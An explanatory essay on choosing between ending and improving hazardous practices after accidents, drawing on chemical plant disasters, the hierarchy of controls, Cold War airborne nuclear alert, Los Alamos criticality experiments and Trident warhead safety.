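# Ending a hazardous practice or making it safer: how to choose after an accident in a high-consequence system

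## The choice and its terms

After a serious accident, the people responsible for a dangerous activity can make it safer or stop doing it. Chemical companies faced this choice after December 1984, when methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Firms elsewhere that stored the same chemical in tanks could fit better alarms and valves, or stop storing it in bulk.

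After the leak, many companies drastically cut their stocks of dangerous materials, according to the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz in *Inherently Safer Plants*. He writes that the leak had drawn attention to how many of these materials companies stored for convenience and could have done without. The choice between ending a hazardous practice and making it safer also comes up with nuclear weapons, power reactors, public health and artificial intelligence, and a common set of terms makes the cases easier to compare.

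### The terms

In a high-consequence system, a single failure can kill many people or do irreversible damage. The hazard is whatever in the system can cause that harm, such as a bomb, a stock of toxic material, or an AI model's ability to break into computers. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) uses the chemical engineers' definition, in which a hazard is an inherent characteristic of a material or of the conditions of its use. Chlorine gas is inherently toxic, for example, so people can remove that hazard only by changing the material or the way they use it.

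A practice is a repeated way of operating that exposes people to a hazard, such as storing methyl isocyanate by the tonne or flying armed bombers in peacetime. Its purpose is the result it is meant to achieve, as distinct from the method. For example, a pesticide plant uses storage tanks to give the next stage of production a steady supply, but tanks are only one way to provide it.

Ending a practice, which safety engineers call elimination, removes that practice's particular route to an accident. Improving it, which they call mitigation, means keeping the practice and lowering the chance or size of an accident. A substitute serves the same purpose after the practice has ended. Hendershot describes a European company that stored many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, between the process that made it and the process that used it. The company replaced this bulk storage with a continuous unit that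 makes phosgene when the second process needs it and feeds it straight in, though the plant still contained some phosgene.

Ending a practice is different from removing a hazard. When the United States stopped flying hydrogen bombs on airborne alert, it still had the bombs, but it had eliminated the chance that one of those flights would crash with bombs on board.

A suspension is a stop with stated or implied conditions for starting again. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an improvement. Substitute risk is the harm that comes from whatever replaces an ended practice, or from having no replacement. A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. Experience is a poor guide to tail risks because most years pass without the loss, whether the yearly chance is one in fifty or one in five thousand.

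### Why engineers put elimination first

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ranks protective measures in five levels. In a print shop whose inks give off solvent vapour, giving up the work that needs those inks would be elimination, the top level. Switching to a plant-based ink would be substitution. Ventilation that draws the vapour away from staff is an engineering control, and rotating staff so that each spends fewer hours beside the press is an administrative control. Respirators and other personal protective equipment are at the bottom. The lowest two levels work only while workers and supervisors keep up the effort.

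Elimination is at the top of the hierarchy of risk control because it removes the hazard, so safety no longer depends on controls that can fail. In December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed with gasoline and the vapour exploded. Brazier (2025), in *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*, reviews the controls that should have prevented the accident. Maintenance errors had disabled the tank's high-level switch, so the alarm did not sound and the automatic shut-off did not work. The level gauge had a history of sticking. After a confused shift handover, the operators did not know that the tank was filling, and they learned of the spill when members of the public phoned to report a vapour cloud.

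At Buncefield, the alarm and the shut-off depended on the same switch, so its failure disabled both layers of protection. If the two layers were independent and each failed once in a hundred times, both would fail together only once in ten thousand.

The sociologist Charles Perrow goes further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and may thereby create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* accepts that Perrow identified real difficulties but calls his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them. The disagreement is over how far engineers can foresee interactions among a system's parts, which presumably varies from one system to the next.

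Some added controls do work. In August 2008 a vessel at an insecticide plant in West Virginia burst during a runaway reaction, and two people died. A tank of methyl isocyanate stood nearby. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, credit a debris shield and water cannons with keeping the accident from spreading to the tank. The plant had them because its risk assessment had identified a nearby explosion and fire as a danger, but it would not have needed them if it had kept no methyl isocyanate on site.

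### Kletz and inherently safer design

The chemical industry's case for avoiding hazards rather than controlling them grew out of an explosion at Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974. In March, staff had found a cracked reactor leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and they later bypassed it with a temporary pipe. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Flixborough Case History* gives the failure of that pipe as the most likely cause and estimates that 30 tons of vapour escaped. The explosion killed 28 workers and injured 36 others, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the British safety regulator, HSE. It happened on a Saturday, when the main office block was empty.

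A badly engineered pipe failed at Flixborough, and the natural remedy is to design such pipes properly. Kletz, then a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, asked why there had been so much cyclohexane to leak. Only a little of the liquid reacted on each pass, so the plant had to keep recirculating most of it, under pressure and above its normal boiling point. Liquid in that state turns to vapour and spray as soon as it escapes. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz* recounts Kletz's argument that the best way to make such a plant safer was to convert more of the material on each pass and hold less of it. His 1978 article "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" took its title from this principle.

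This led to inherently safer design, for which Kletz identified four principles. Engineers can use less of the hazardous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form or under milder conditions, or limit the effects of a failure through the design itself rather than through added equipment that may break or that people may neglect. As an example of a milder form, Hendershot cites a process in which a 28 percent solution of ammonia in water replaced pure ammonia. This cut the distance a dangerous cloud could travel downwind after a leak by a factor of up to ten.

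Most of these methods reduce a hazard while the practice continues, so Kletz's slogan supports ending a practice less strongly than it seems to. He called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas" and denied that they led to absolute safety.

### What the ranking leaves out

The hierarchy of controls ranks five levels of control by how reliably they protect people from a hazard. Someone choosing after an accident also needs to know how valuable the practice is and how dangerous its replacement would be, which the ranking doesn't take into account.

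Buncefield shows why it is hard to judge what a practice is worth. The depot existed to store fuel, so removing the fuel would have eliminated the hazard but left the depot with no purpose, and customers would have had to find fuel elsewhere. Brazier also considers supplying the depot by road or rail tanker instead of by pipeline. Spills would be much less likely and much smaller, but the tankers would introduce transport risks.

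The risks of a replacement can take decades to appear. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, light hydrocarbons or sulphur dioxide, which are variously toxic, flammable and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to avoid those hazards. Scientists discovered only later that CFCs could damage the environment, and industry has since had to replace them. Hendershot concludes that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that engineers have to check every other hazard separately.

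His example of car air bags is an even greater problem for the ranking, because an improvement served people better than elimination did. Early air bags sometimes injured or killed small people, mostly women and children, in collisions that would not otherwise have seriously hurt them. One response was to let owners disarm the bag. This eliminated the bag's hazard, which is the top option in the hierarchy, but left occupants more exposed in a serious crash. Manufacturers later built less forceful bags that protect people in severe collisions without injuring them in mild ones.

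The agencies that publish the hierarchy know this. NIOSH advises employers to compare a substitute's new risks with the original ones, and *Hazard Prevention and Control*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists feasibility and permanence as well as effectiveness as grounds for selecting a control. But this is advice on how to use the ranking, and a reader who remembers only the pyramid will not know it.

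### Between improving and ending

Few real decisions are a straight choice between carrying on and stopping for ever. Between the two lies a range of measures, which runs roughly as follows:

- Doing less of it. Suppose that each operation carries a one in 100,000 chance of an accident. A thousand operations a year then give a yearly chance of about 1 percent, and five hundred give about half a percent. The worst possible accident is as bad as before.
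- Restricting where it happens or who may do it. An operator might move the practice away from towns, or allow only specially trained crews to carry it out. The practice goes on, with fewer people in danger or fewer mistakes.
- Suspending it. The practice stops, usually with its staff and equipment in place, and those in charge expect to resume.
- Banning it until someone meets a condition. This is also a suspension, but with a different default: the practice stays stopped unless its supporters can show that they have met the condition.
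- Ending it for good, with no provision for a return.

NIOSH classes doing less of a practice and restricting access to it as administrative controls, though they may look like steps towards ending it. They rank one level above gloves and goggles because they depend on people observing a limit day after day. Brazier makes the same distinction for stocks of fuel. A smaller tank is an inherent change, while a rule to keep less in a big tank is administrative, since anyone who breaks or forgets the rule can still fill the tank.

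Storing less of a hazardous material does not always reduce the amount that escapes or the likelihood of an accident. At Buncefield, the flow from the pipeline determined how much gasoline escaped, regardless of the tank's size, and Brazier notes an argument that fewer and smaller tanks would have made an overfill more likely.

Unlike the other measures, a suspension may end in a restart, which carries its own risk. The West Virginia vessel burst while the plant was starting up again after a long outage to upgrade its equipment and control system.

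### Reopening a choice made at the design stage

NIOSH advises using elimination at the design stage, when it may be the simplest and cheapest measure available, and warns that it can be among the hardest to introduce into an existing process. Murphy and Ackroyd similarly note that changing a solvent or raw material in a chemical plant is often difficult late in a project. Yet designers have often failed to consider elimination when it would have been easiest. Kletz told Flavell-While that most designers trusted their ability to control hazards and gave little thought to holding smaller stocks until Flixborough and, above all, Bhopal destroyed that confidence.

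An accident is a reason to reconsider whether to end a practice or make it safer, because it changes the evidence. Hendershot describes a pipe that burst in an empty building at a plant making methyl isothiocyanate, a chemical related to the one released at Bhopal. Operators had left the heated pipe full of waste liquid, as the plant's procedures had allowed for more than 20 years. Laboratory work then uncovered a previously unknown decomposition reaction, promoted by water and triggered by overheating.

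The company ended part of the practice by removing sources of water wherever it could, mostly in equipment far from the broken pipe. It made the rest safer by fitting automatic heating cut-outs and larger pressure-relief devices to several vessels. Removing the water sources meant the plant could no longer recycle some of its waste streams and had to dispose of them. The company weighed this drawback, which the investigators judged smaller than the risk of another decomposition.

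Hendershot recommends asking questions in a fixed order after an accident. The first is whether the designer can eliminate the hazard or, if not, make it smaller. The next is whether these changes create new hazards. The last questions cover barriers, alarms and procedures for the remaining risk, and lessons for other systems. Many investigations start near the end of that list. The magazine *Safety+Health* describes a minor accident to a worker taking a sample, where the investigation covers training, protective equipment and the sampling station. A further question is whether the worker needed to take the sample at all. Kletz asked a similar question about the Challenger space shuttle, which was lost in 1986 after a seal between two rocket sections failed. Engineers improved the seal, but Kletz asked whether the rocket had to be built in sections.

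By the time anyone considers ending a practice, stopping is harder than never starting would have been. Either choice gives up the practice's expected benefits, but ending an established one also means dismantling equipment, building a substitute, retraining people, and doing without the service or finding it elsewhere in the meantime. Money already spent on the old plant is not one of these added burdens, because it is gone whatever the decision, although managers may find that hard to accept.

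Habit and organisation also make it harder to end a hazardous practice. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation that holds less hazardous material and can halve the capital cost of the distillation equipment. Very few were in use when he wrote, even at the company that had invented it. Operating managers doubted that rotating equipment was reliable, and project engineers would not risk a delay for a saving that was small compared with the cost of the whole project. Ending a practice will meet more resistance when doing so costs money, since even this safer and cheaper machine sold slowly.

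### The steps of the decision

The people responsible can decide in five steps, ordered so that they ask whether the practice is necessary before settling on an improvement.

1. Set out the options. State the purpose separately from the practice, then list the substitutes that could serve it and the improvements that would keep it, including the partial measures in between.
2. Test the improvements. Ask what evidence could show that each one lowers the risk far enough, and whether anyone can obtain that evidence before the next accident.
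3. Count the harm of ending. This covers the risks of the substitute, the loss of whatever the practice provided, and the people on whom both would fall.
4. Choose, by a rule that fits the size of the possible loss. One such rule, common in British industry, is to bring risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.
5. Carry out the decision. An improvement needs upkeep, and an ending needs something to stop the practice from coming back once memory of the accident has faded.

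## Two nuclear practices that ended after a second accident

In two parts of the American nuclear weapons programme, the people in charge made a dangerous practice safer after an accident, then stopped it after another. One practice was keeping bombers in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs on board. The other was stacking material around a ball of plutonium by hand until it was close to a chain reaction. Whether they should have stopped after the first accident depends on why each practice ended, and for the bombers the evidence on that is more mixed than the sequence of events suggests.

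### Why the bombers flew armed

In the late 1950s American planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy US bombers on the ground. From October 1957 Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that ran the bombers, kept some of them on ground alert, loaded with bombs and able to take off within 15 minutes. Its commander, General Thomas Power, also wanted some bombers in the air at all times. A bomber in the air would survive the destruction of its base and could still retaliate, so a Soviet leader would gain less by striking first.

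SAC began regular airborne alerts in 1958 and had flown more than 6,000 of these missions by early 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011). From 1961 the programme was called Operation Chrome Dome. B-52 crews refuelled in the air on 24-hour missions, some around Canada and some across the Atlantic to the Mediterranean. Up to 12 bombers were aloft at any time, each generally carrying four hydrogen bombs or two larger ones, according to Kristensen's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (2004).

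The main purpose of the flights was to survive a first strike, but they also served as display and training. Power told Congress in February 1959 that "we must impress Mr. Khrushchev that we have it", according to the official history of alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991). The flights were officially called airborne indoctrination training, and crews did use them to practise for a crisis in which far more bombers would go up. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, SAC flew as many as 75 armed sorties a day.

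One B-52 had the separate job of circling over Thule, an American air base in Greenland whose radar would give early warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If the radar signal stopped, the crew could tell headquarters whether a cable had failed or a war had started.

### Palomares and the cut in flights

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 approached its tanker a little too fast while refuelling near the coast of Spain. The tanker's boom struck the bomber, a wing broke off, and both aircraft crashed near the village of Palomares. Seven of the eleven crew members died. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell on land. The conventional explosive in two of them went off and spread plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

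The US Navy sent more than 30 ships to look for the fourth bomb and raised it from the sea bed after 80 days. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up and removed 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation for disposal in the United States.

Before Palomares, in January 1961, another B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two multi-megaton bombs. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes how the break-up pulled out safety pins and started the arming sequence in both bombs. A switch in the "safe" position kept one from detonating. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, later said that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

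Two more armed B-52s crashed, one in California in March 1961 and one in Maryland in January 1964. The Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure after Goldsboro and continued the flights. SAC's official history omits all three crashes and describes alert operations as incident-free until Palomares, which is a reason to be careful with its account of why the flights ended.

The programme shrank after Palomares. According to Strategic Air Command (SAC), 12 B-52s were on airborne alert at the end of 1965, three at the end of 1966 and four at the end of 1967. Air & Space Forces Magazine also gives a figure of four but places the cut before Palomares. Both can be right only if SAC made the cut between 1 and 16 January 1966. A later date seems more likely, partly because the accident closed the Mediterranean route. Flights on that route crossed Spain, whose government refused to let nuclear-armed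 aircraft back into its airspace, according to *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted.

Cutting the flights from twelve a day to four reduced the yearly chance of a crash by two-thirds, if each flight was as risky as before, but each remaining bomber carried the same load. The flight over Thule was among those that continued.

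### McNamara and the Joint Chiefs

Senior civilians in the Defense Department wanted to go further and, according to Unredacted, had been trying to end the programme for several years. SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed them.

The argument over the flights had reached McNamara before the Palomares collision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SAC Airborne Alert Indoctrination Program* (1965), a set of papers from that December, includes a memorandum to him about the flights from General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It is dated 9 December, 39 days before the collision.

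Airborne alert was a small part of a much larger dispute between McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The official history of the Joint Chiefs for these years says they disagreed with him on a broad range of issues. The *Summary* of papers on nuclear policy from 1964 to 1968, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, lists some of them: McNamara opposed a new bomber, resisted calls for more missiles and argued against a national missile defence.

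McNamara also wanted to save money on the bombers he already had. In his 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he proposed fewer crews for each aircraft and keeping 43 percent of the bomber force on alert, rather than the 53 percent the Chiefs recommended. He expected these measures, together with changes in how SAC based its B-52s, to save $100–200 million in the 1968 budget year and about $1 billion over five years.

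Against this background, four flights a day looks like a compromise. McNamara got most of the reduction he wanted, and SAC kept the practice, along with the crews and procedures it would need to increase the flights again.

### Thule

On 21 January 1968 the B-52 watching Thule caught fire after the crew placed extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. They used up their fire extinguishers, the cabin filled with smoke, and they bailed out. Six of the seven survived. The empty bomber crashed on sea ice seven and a half miles from the base, and the conventional explosive in all four bombs went off, scattering plutonium over the ice. Again there was no nuclear explosion. The clean-up lasted until September and involved 700 people from 70 agencies, who removed 237,000 cubic feet of radioactive snow, ice and water.

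Greenland belonged to Denmark, which did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory and was less than 48 hours from a national election. According to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the American ambassador warned Washington on 22 January that the repercussions might be severe, and within hours the Danish foreign minister and then the prime minister had said publicly that Denmark's policy ruled out flights over Greenland with nuclear weapons. But according to Kristensen, SAC had been making at least two such flights a day for almost a decade without informing the Danish government.

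That same day, SAC ordered crews to take the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft.

The crash could probably have had worse consequences than contamination and a diplomatic crisis. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that headquarters had three ways of knowing whether Thule had been destroyed: the base's own communications, sensors that would signal a nuclear explosion, and the B-52 overhead. If the burning bomber had crashed on or near the base and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, communications would have gone dead, the sensors would have detected a blast, and nobody in the aircraft would have answered the radio. Each of these signs would have pointed to a Soviet attack.

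Sagan's full scenario requires a nuclear explosion. Engineers had designed the bombs to make one unlikely in a crash, and none of the eight bombs at Palomares and Thule produced one. A crash onto the radar without a nuclear explosion would have looked less like an attack, and officers at headquarters might well have waited for other evidence before acting.

Even so, he identifies a real flaw in the arrangement. SAC was using the bomber as an independent check on the radar, yet a single accident could have knocked out both, much as one faulty switch disabled both the alarm and the shut-off at Buncefield. The National Security Archive notes that a 1959 study at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had already warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear war. Nine years later, SAC still had an armed bomber circling the place where that mistake would have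 been easiest to make.

### What replaced the flights

The order of 22 January ended the routine carrying of nuclear weapons on airborne alert, but some flights continued. Kristensen describes a 1969 mission to monitor Thule in which the aircraft carried no nuclear weapons and avoided Greenland's airspace, so watching the radar there had never required a bomber to carry hydrogen bombs.

For retaliation, the main substitute was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which SAC kept ready in hardened underground silos. SAC had 978 ICBMs on alert at the end of 1968, and the Navy had additional missiles on submarines at sea. Bombers went back to standing alert on the ground, but their number fell from 223 at the end of 1967 to 166 a year later and 100 at the end of 1969, because the Vietnam War was taking aircraft and crews. SAC also revived a plan to scatter its bombers over many airfields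 in a crisis, so that an attacker would have more targets to hit and more aircraft could take off quickly.

Missiles in silos were less useful than bombers for a show of force. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon had SAC fly nuclear-armed B-52s again for several days as a secret signal to the Soviet Union, as Sagan and Jeremi Suri describe in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003). The 1968 order had ended the daily armed flights but had not made such a flight impossible. In 2007 a B-52 crew carried nuclear missiles across the United States by mistake.

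### Assembling plutonium by hand

The other practice was older and involved only a few people. Physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, needed to know how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction and how the surrounding material changed that amount. Bomb designers needed these figures, and so did anyone who had to store or handle plutonium without setting off a reaction.

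When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, just sustains itself if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1. An assembly is critical when k is 1. A reflector is a layer of material that bounces escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, which raises k. Physicists could approach criticality by adding reflector a little at a time while they watched the neutron counters.

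A person can do this by hand only because about 0.2 percent of the neutrons come out late, typically by some seconds. While k is between 1 and about 1.002, the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons and grows slowly enough for someone to pull back. Above about 1.002, the prompt neutrons, which come out at once, are enough to keep the reaction growing without the delayed ones.

A prompt neutron takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second to cause the next fission. If prompt neutrons alone push k to 1.001, the power nearly triples every thousand generations, or every hundred-thousandth of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, which is too slow to stop the burst. It stops when the metal heats up and expands, and by then anyone standing close may have received a fatal dose.

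On 21 August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core of about 6 kilograms. He was working alone, with only a guard in the building. As he moved the last brick over the assembly, he saw from the counters that adding it would take the core past critical. He pulled back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the centre. He quickly removed it, but died of radiation sickness within a month. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan, Pruvost and colleagues, 2000), a survey by American and Russian specialists published by Los Alamos, describes the accident.

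The laboratory kept the practice but tightened the rules, which now required at least two people, at least two neutron monitors giving an audible signal, and a plan made beforehand for what might go wrong. Staff also began to discuss machines that could do the work by remote control.

These rules were a sensible way to keep an experimenter from missing a warning. But Daghlian dropped the brick while responding to a warning, and a second person in the room could not have caught the brick in time.

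On 21 May 1946 another physicist, Louis Slotin, was demonstrating the technique to colleagues with the same plutonium core. This time the reflector was a pair of beryllium half-shells. Slotin lowered the upper shell with one hand and used a screwdriver in the other to keep one edge from closing. The screwdriver slipped and the shell dropped into place. Slotin died nine days later. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that he received about 2,100 rem and that the next highest dose, to a colleague in the room, was about 360 rem.

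Eight people were present, well above the new minimum of two, but having more people there only meant that the burst irradiated more of them. The instruments could not prevent the burst once the shell had fallen. Slotin had removed the spacers that should have held the shells apart, so a stricter rule might have saved him if someone had enforced it. But he was the expert in the room and the others had come to learn from him, so they were unlikely to challenge him.

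Los Alamos then stopped assembling critical masses by hand. It moved the experiments to a canyon site where machines brought the parts together while the operators stayed about a quarter of a mile away. The measurements continued for the same purpose.

Accidents also continued. In February 1957 a remotely operated uranium assembly called Lady Godiva produced a burst of about 1.2 × 10^17 fissions, twelve times the size of the burst that killed Daghlian and forty times the size of the one that killed Slotin. The burst damaged the machine, but nobody received a significant dose. This accident is better evidence for ending the practice than either death, because it shows the result of the same kind of failure with nobody beside the core.

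The change covered only one practice at one laboratory. In December 1958, a criticality accident in a plutonium-processing tank at Los Alamos killed an operator who was not doing an experiment. In June 1997, an experimenter at Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, was placing parts of a uranium assembly by hand when one slipped from his grasp, and he died within three days.

### Whether the accidents ended the flights

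Slotin's death led fairly directly to the end of the practice at Los Alamos. Physicists still wanted the measurements and went on taking them by other means. It also helped that staff had been thinking about remote machines since Daghlian's accident, and that the end of the war had made the work much less urgent.

Airborne alert is a harder case because its purpose may already have been fading. SAC's historians accept that Palomares and Thule contributed to the end of airborne alert but write that "they alone were insufficient to end it". They cite the rising cost of the flights and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack. More than 90 percent of these missiles were on alert at any time, and they were much cheaper to operate than bombers. With hundreds of them ready in silos, a dozen airborne bombers added little to the certainty of retaliation. On this reading, Thule only prompted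 a decision that was coming anyway. Unredacted presents a similar view, that the accident gave senior officials the opportunity they had been waiting for.

SAC's counts for 31 December of each year allow a rough test.

| Year | B-52s on airborne alert | ICBMs on alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 12 | 143 |
| 1963 | 11 | 426 |
| 1964 | 9 | 864 |
| 1965 | 12 | 829 |
| 1966 | 3 | 887 |
| 1967 | 4 | 955 |
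| 1968 | 0 | 978 |

Missiles alone do not seem to explain the decision to end the flights. The number of ICBMs on alert rose almost sixfold between 1962 and 1965, but as many armed B-52s were in the air in 1965 as in 1962. Flights fell in 1966, the year of the Palomares accident, when the missile force barely grew. They then continued at three or four a day for about two years and stopped the day after the Thule accident.

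The accidents therefore explain the timing much better than the missiles do. But a practice can continue for years after it has lost its purpose if the organisation running it wants to keep it, as SAC clearly did. Budget decisions also take time to have an effect. If McNamara was already pressing for a cut in December 1965, the number of flights might have fallen in 1966 even without the collision over Spain.

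A citation by the State Department's Office of the Historian fits that possibility. The office's source for the ending of airborne alert is a document that comes two places after one dated 10 December 1965, in a collection arranged broadly by date. This suggests that officials were discussing an end to the flights in late 1965 or early 1966, close to the date of Wheeler's memorandum.

The declassified papers show that McNamara and the Chiefs were already considering the future of the flights before either of the overseas accidents, and that money was one of McNamara's reasons for wanting fewer bombers on alert. They do not show that he would have won by 1968 without Thule, and the two years of reduced flying suggest that he had not won yet.

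Neither reading gives enough weight to the governments whose territory lay under the flight paths. Spain called the return of nuclear overflights "out of the question" for the foreseeable future. After four months of negotiations following the Thule accident, the United States had to agree to consult Denmark before any future overflight with nuclear weapons or storage of them in Greenland. American officials had fought to regain these rights in both countries. They may have wanted them for transport or wartime use, but their effort would be odd if they thought armed flights had no further value. Either way, SAC had lost some of the airspace it needed because of the accidents.

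Missiles had probably made the flights dispensable by about 1965, but SAC could probably have gone on defending them for some years if the accidents at Palomares and Thule had not caused so much trouble abroad. If so, the accidents determined when the flights ended, and nobody had to bring them back because missiles had taken their place. Without a substitute, a second accident might well have led to another round of improvements.

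### Why two cases do not make a rule

Both practices were chosen for this section because they ended. Choosing cases this way makes it look as if accidents lead to endings, because it leaves out practices that continued after an accident. A fair test would start with a set of accidents and then check whether each practice ended or continued.

Such a test would include ground alert. In January 1958, a B-47 carrying a nuclear weapon burned during an alert exercise at Sidi Slimane, an American base in Morocco. In December 1964, during another alert exercise, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. Both accidents left radioactive contamination, but SAC kept armed bombers on ground alert until September 1991. It had no equally good way of getting bombers off the ground within minutes, and both accidents happened on its own bases, where it faced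 no angry host population.

Even airborne alert fits the pattern of ending after a second accident only if the count starts in 1966. Two earlier accidents, at Goldsboro and in California, happened within two months of each other in early 1961. SAC responded by strengthening the aircraft and, later that year, making the flights a regular operation called Chrome Dome.

Keeping armed bombers in the air was easier to defend after Goldsboro than after Palomares, even though Goldsboro came closer to a nuclear explosion. SAC had five ICBMs on alert at the end of 1960, three weeks before Goldsboro, and 829 at the end of 1965, just before Palomares. A commander who grounded the armed bombers in 1961 would have been relying for retaliation mainly on aircraft that a surprise attack might have destroyed on their runways. That argument was much weaker by 1966, yet the bombers flew armed for two more years.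 Los Alamos also had less reason to continue after Daghlian's death, because stopping would have meant some delay to the measurements and the country was no longer fighting a war.

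## Setting out the options: purpose, substitutes and improvements

The options depend on how the people responsible describe the practice's purpose, and the exact activity that would stop, before they list substitutes or improvements. Los Alamos stopped assembling plutonium by hand but continued its criticality measurements. If the laboratory had called the practice "criticality research", ending it would have meant giving up the research, which nobody would have agreed to.

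### Drawing the line around a practice

Hendershot illustrates the difference with lawn mowers. The purpose of a rotary mower is to keep grass short, and its hazard is a sharp blade turning at high speed. An owner who states the purpose as "mowing" will think of a guard over the blade, or a switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. If the owner states the purpose as "short grass" instead, they may also think of replacing the mower with a string trimmer, which has no blade, or with grazing sheep.

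The description of the practice matters as much. A description that is too broad includes the purpose, which makes ending the practice look impossible. If the description is too narrow, people can stop the named activity and still be exposed to the hazard through a related one.

The handling of the SRAM-A, an American nuclear missile, shows the second mistake. Bombers on ground alert carried it, and experts had warned since 1974 that a fire or a collision on the runway might scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In June 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off the alert bombers. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, thought this insufficient because the Air Force was keeping the missile in its war reserve. In a crisis, crews would load it again, in a hurry and under great stress, so Cheney had ended the practice only for ordinary times, when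 an accident was least likely.

A workable method is to trace the steps that led to the accident and pick the smallest activity that, if ended, would prevent the same sequence. A further check can then show whether that sequence could also occur through another activity that the description leaves out.

The two lists that follow need equal effort, because otherwise the difference in their quality will determine the choice. A decision-maker will keep the practice after comparing a carefully engineered improvement with a crude substitute, but will end it if the improvement is only a new set of warning signs and the substitute is clever.

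### Warheads around a rocket motor

Trident is the US Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missile. In 1990 the Navy had an older model, the C-4, and a new one, the D-5, each able to carry eight warheads. Inside each warhead, conventional explosive surrounds a plutonium core, called the pit, and compresses it to start the nuclear explosion.

In May 1990 the Washington Post reported safety concerns inside the Energy Department, which builds nuclear warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), investigators there had found that burning missile propellant might make the W88, the new warhead for the D-5 missile, spread nuclear debris or even detonate. Cheney replied that the W88 was a safe weapon "when properly and safely deployed".

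Later that year a panel of three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell, reported to the House Armed Services Committee on the safety of the whole nuclear arsenal. New three-dimensional computer models of explosions, rather than a Trident accident, had prompted the review. They showed that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than the older two-dimensional models had suggested.

The panel's concern about Trident came from the missile's layout. The Navy wanted three rocket stages for maximum range, but the missile had to fit an existing launch tube. The designers saved length by putting the third stage in the middle of a ring of warheads. On land-based missiles, the warheads sit above the motor, with other parts in between.

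Two further choices made this arrangement more dangerous. The third stage used a high-energy propellant (class 1.1) that can detonate as well as burn. The warheads used conventional explosive, which is much easier to set off than the insensitive explosive American designers were by then using in most new weapons. If the motor detonated, fragments would strike the sides of all eight warheads.

*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Harvey and Michalowski, 1994) describes when this seemed most likely to happen. Workers at the submarine base assembled the C-4 missile in a building on shore, fitted the warheads around the third stage and closed the nose. They drove the complete missile to the wharf, where a crane raised it over the submarine and lowered it into the tube. A C-4 weighs about 32 tonnes and a D-5 about 58, most of it propellant.

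A falling missile would probably hit the ground too slowly to detonate its propellant directly, but the impact could start a fire. Harvey and Michalowski list four ways this could develop:

- The fire melts the plutonium, which escapes from the warhead and burns.
- The fall cracks the explosive in a warhead, which then burns fast enough to detonate.
- An explosion of the burning propellant throws the warheads clear more or less intact.
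- The missile takes off, falls back and hits the ground hard enough to detonate the third stage.

All but the third would spread plutonium widely. The bases are near Seattle and Jacksonville, Florida. A release of 10 kilograms of plutonium would cause an estimated 20 to 3,000 additional cancer deaths over 30 years, depending on the weather and other assumptions. Natural radiation would cause about 750 cancer deaths in the same population. Cleaning up a contaminated city could cost billions of dollars.

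### Redesigning the missile or changing how crews load it

Drell and colleagues presented a "tough choice" between continuing to build the D-5 and W88 as designed and redesigning them with less sensitive materials. The timing favoured a redesign because W88 production had stopped when the plant that made the pits shut down.

The redesign would have reduced performance somewhat. With insensitive explosive in the warheads, the Navy would have had to accept slightly smaller yields, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. Using class 1.3 propellant, which is very hard to detonate, in the third stage alone would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent.

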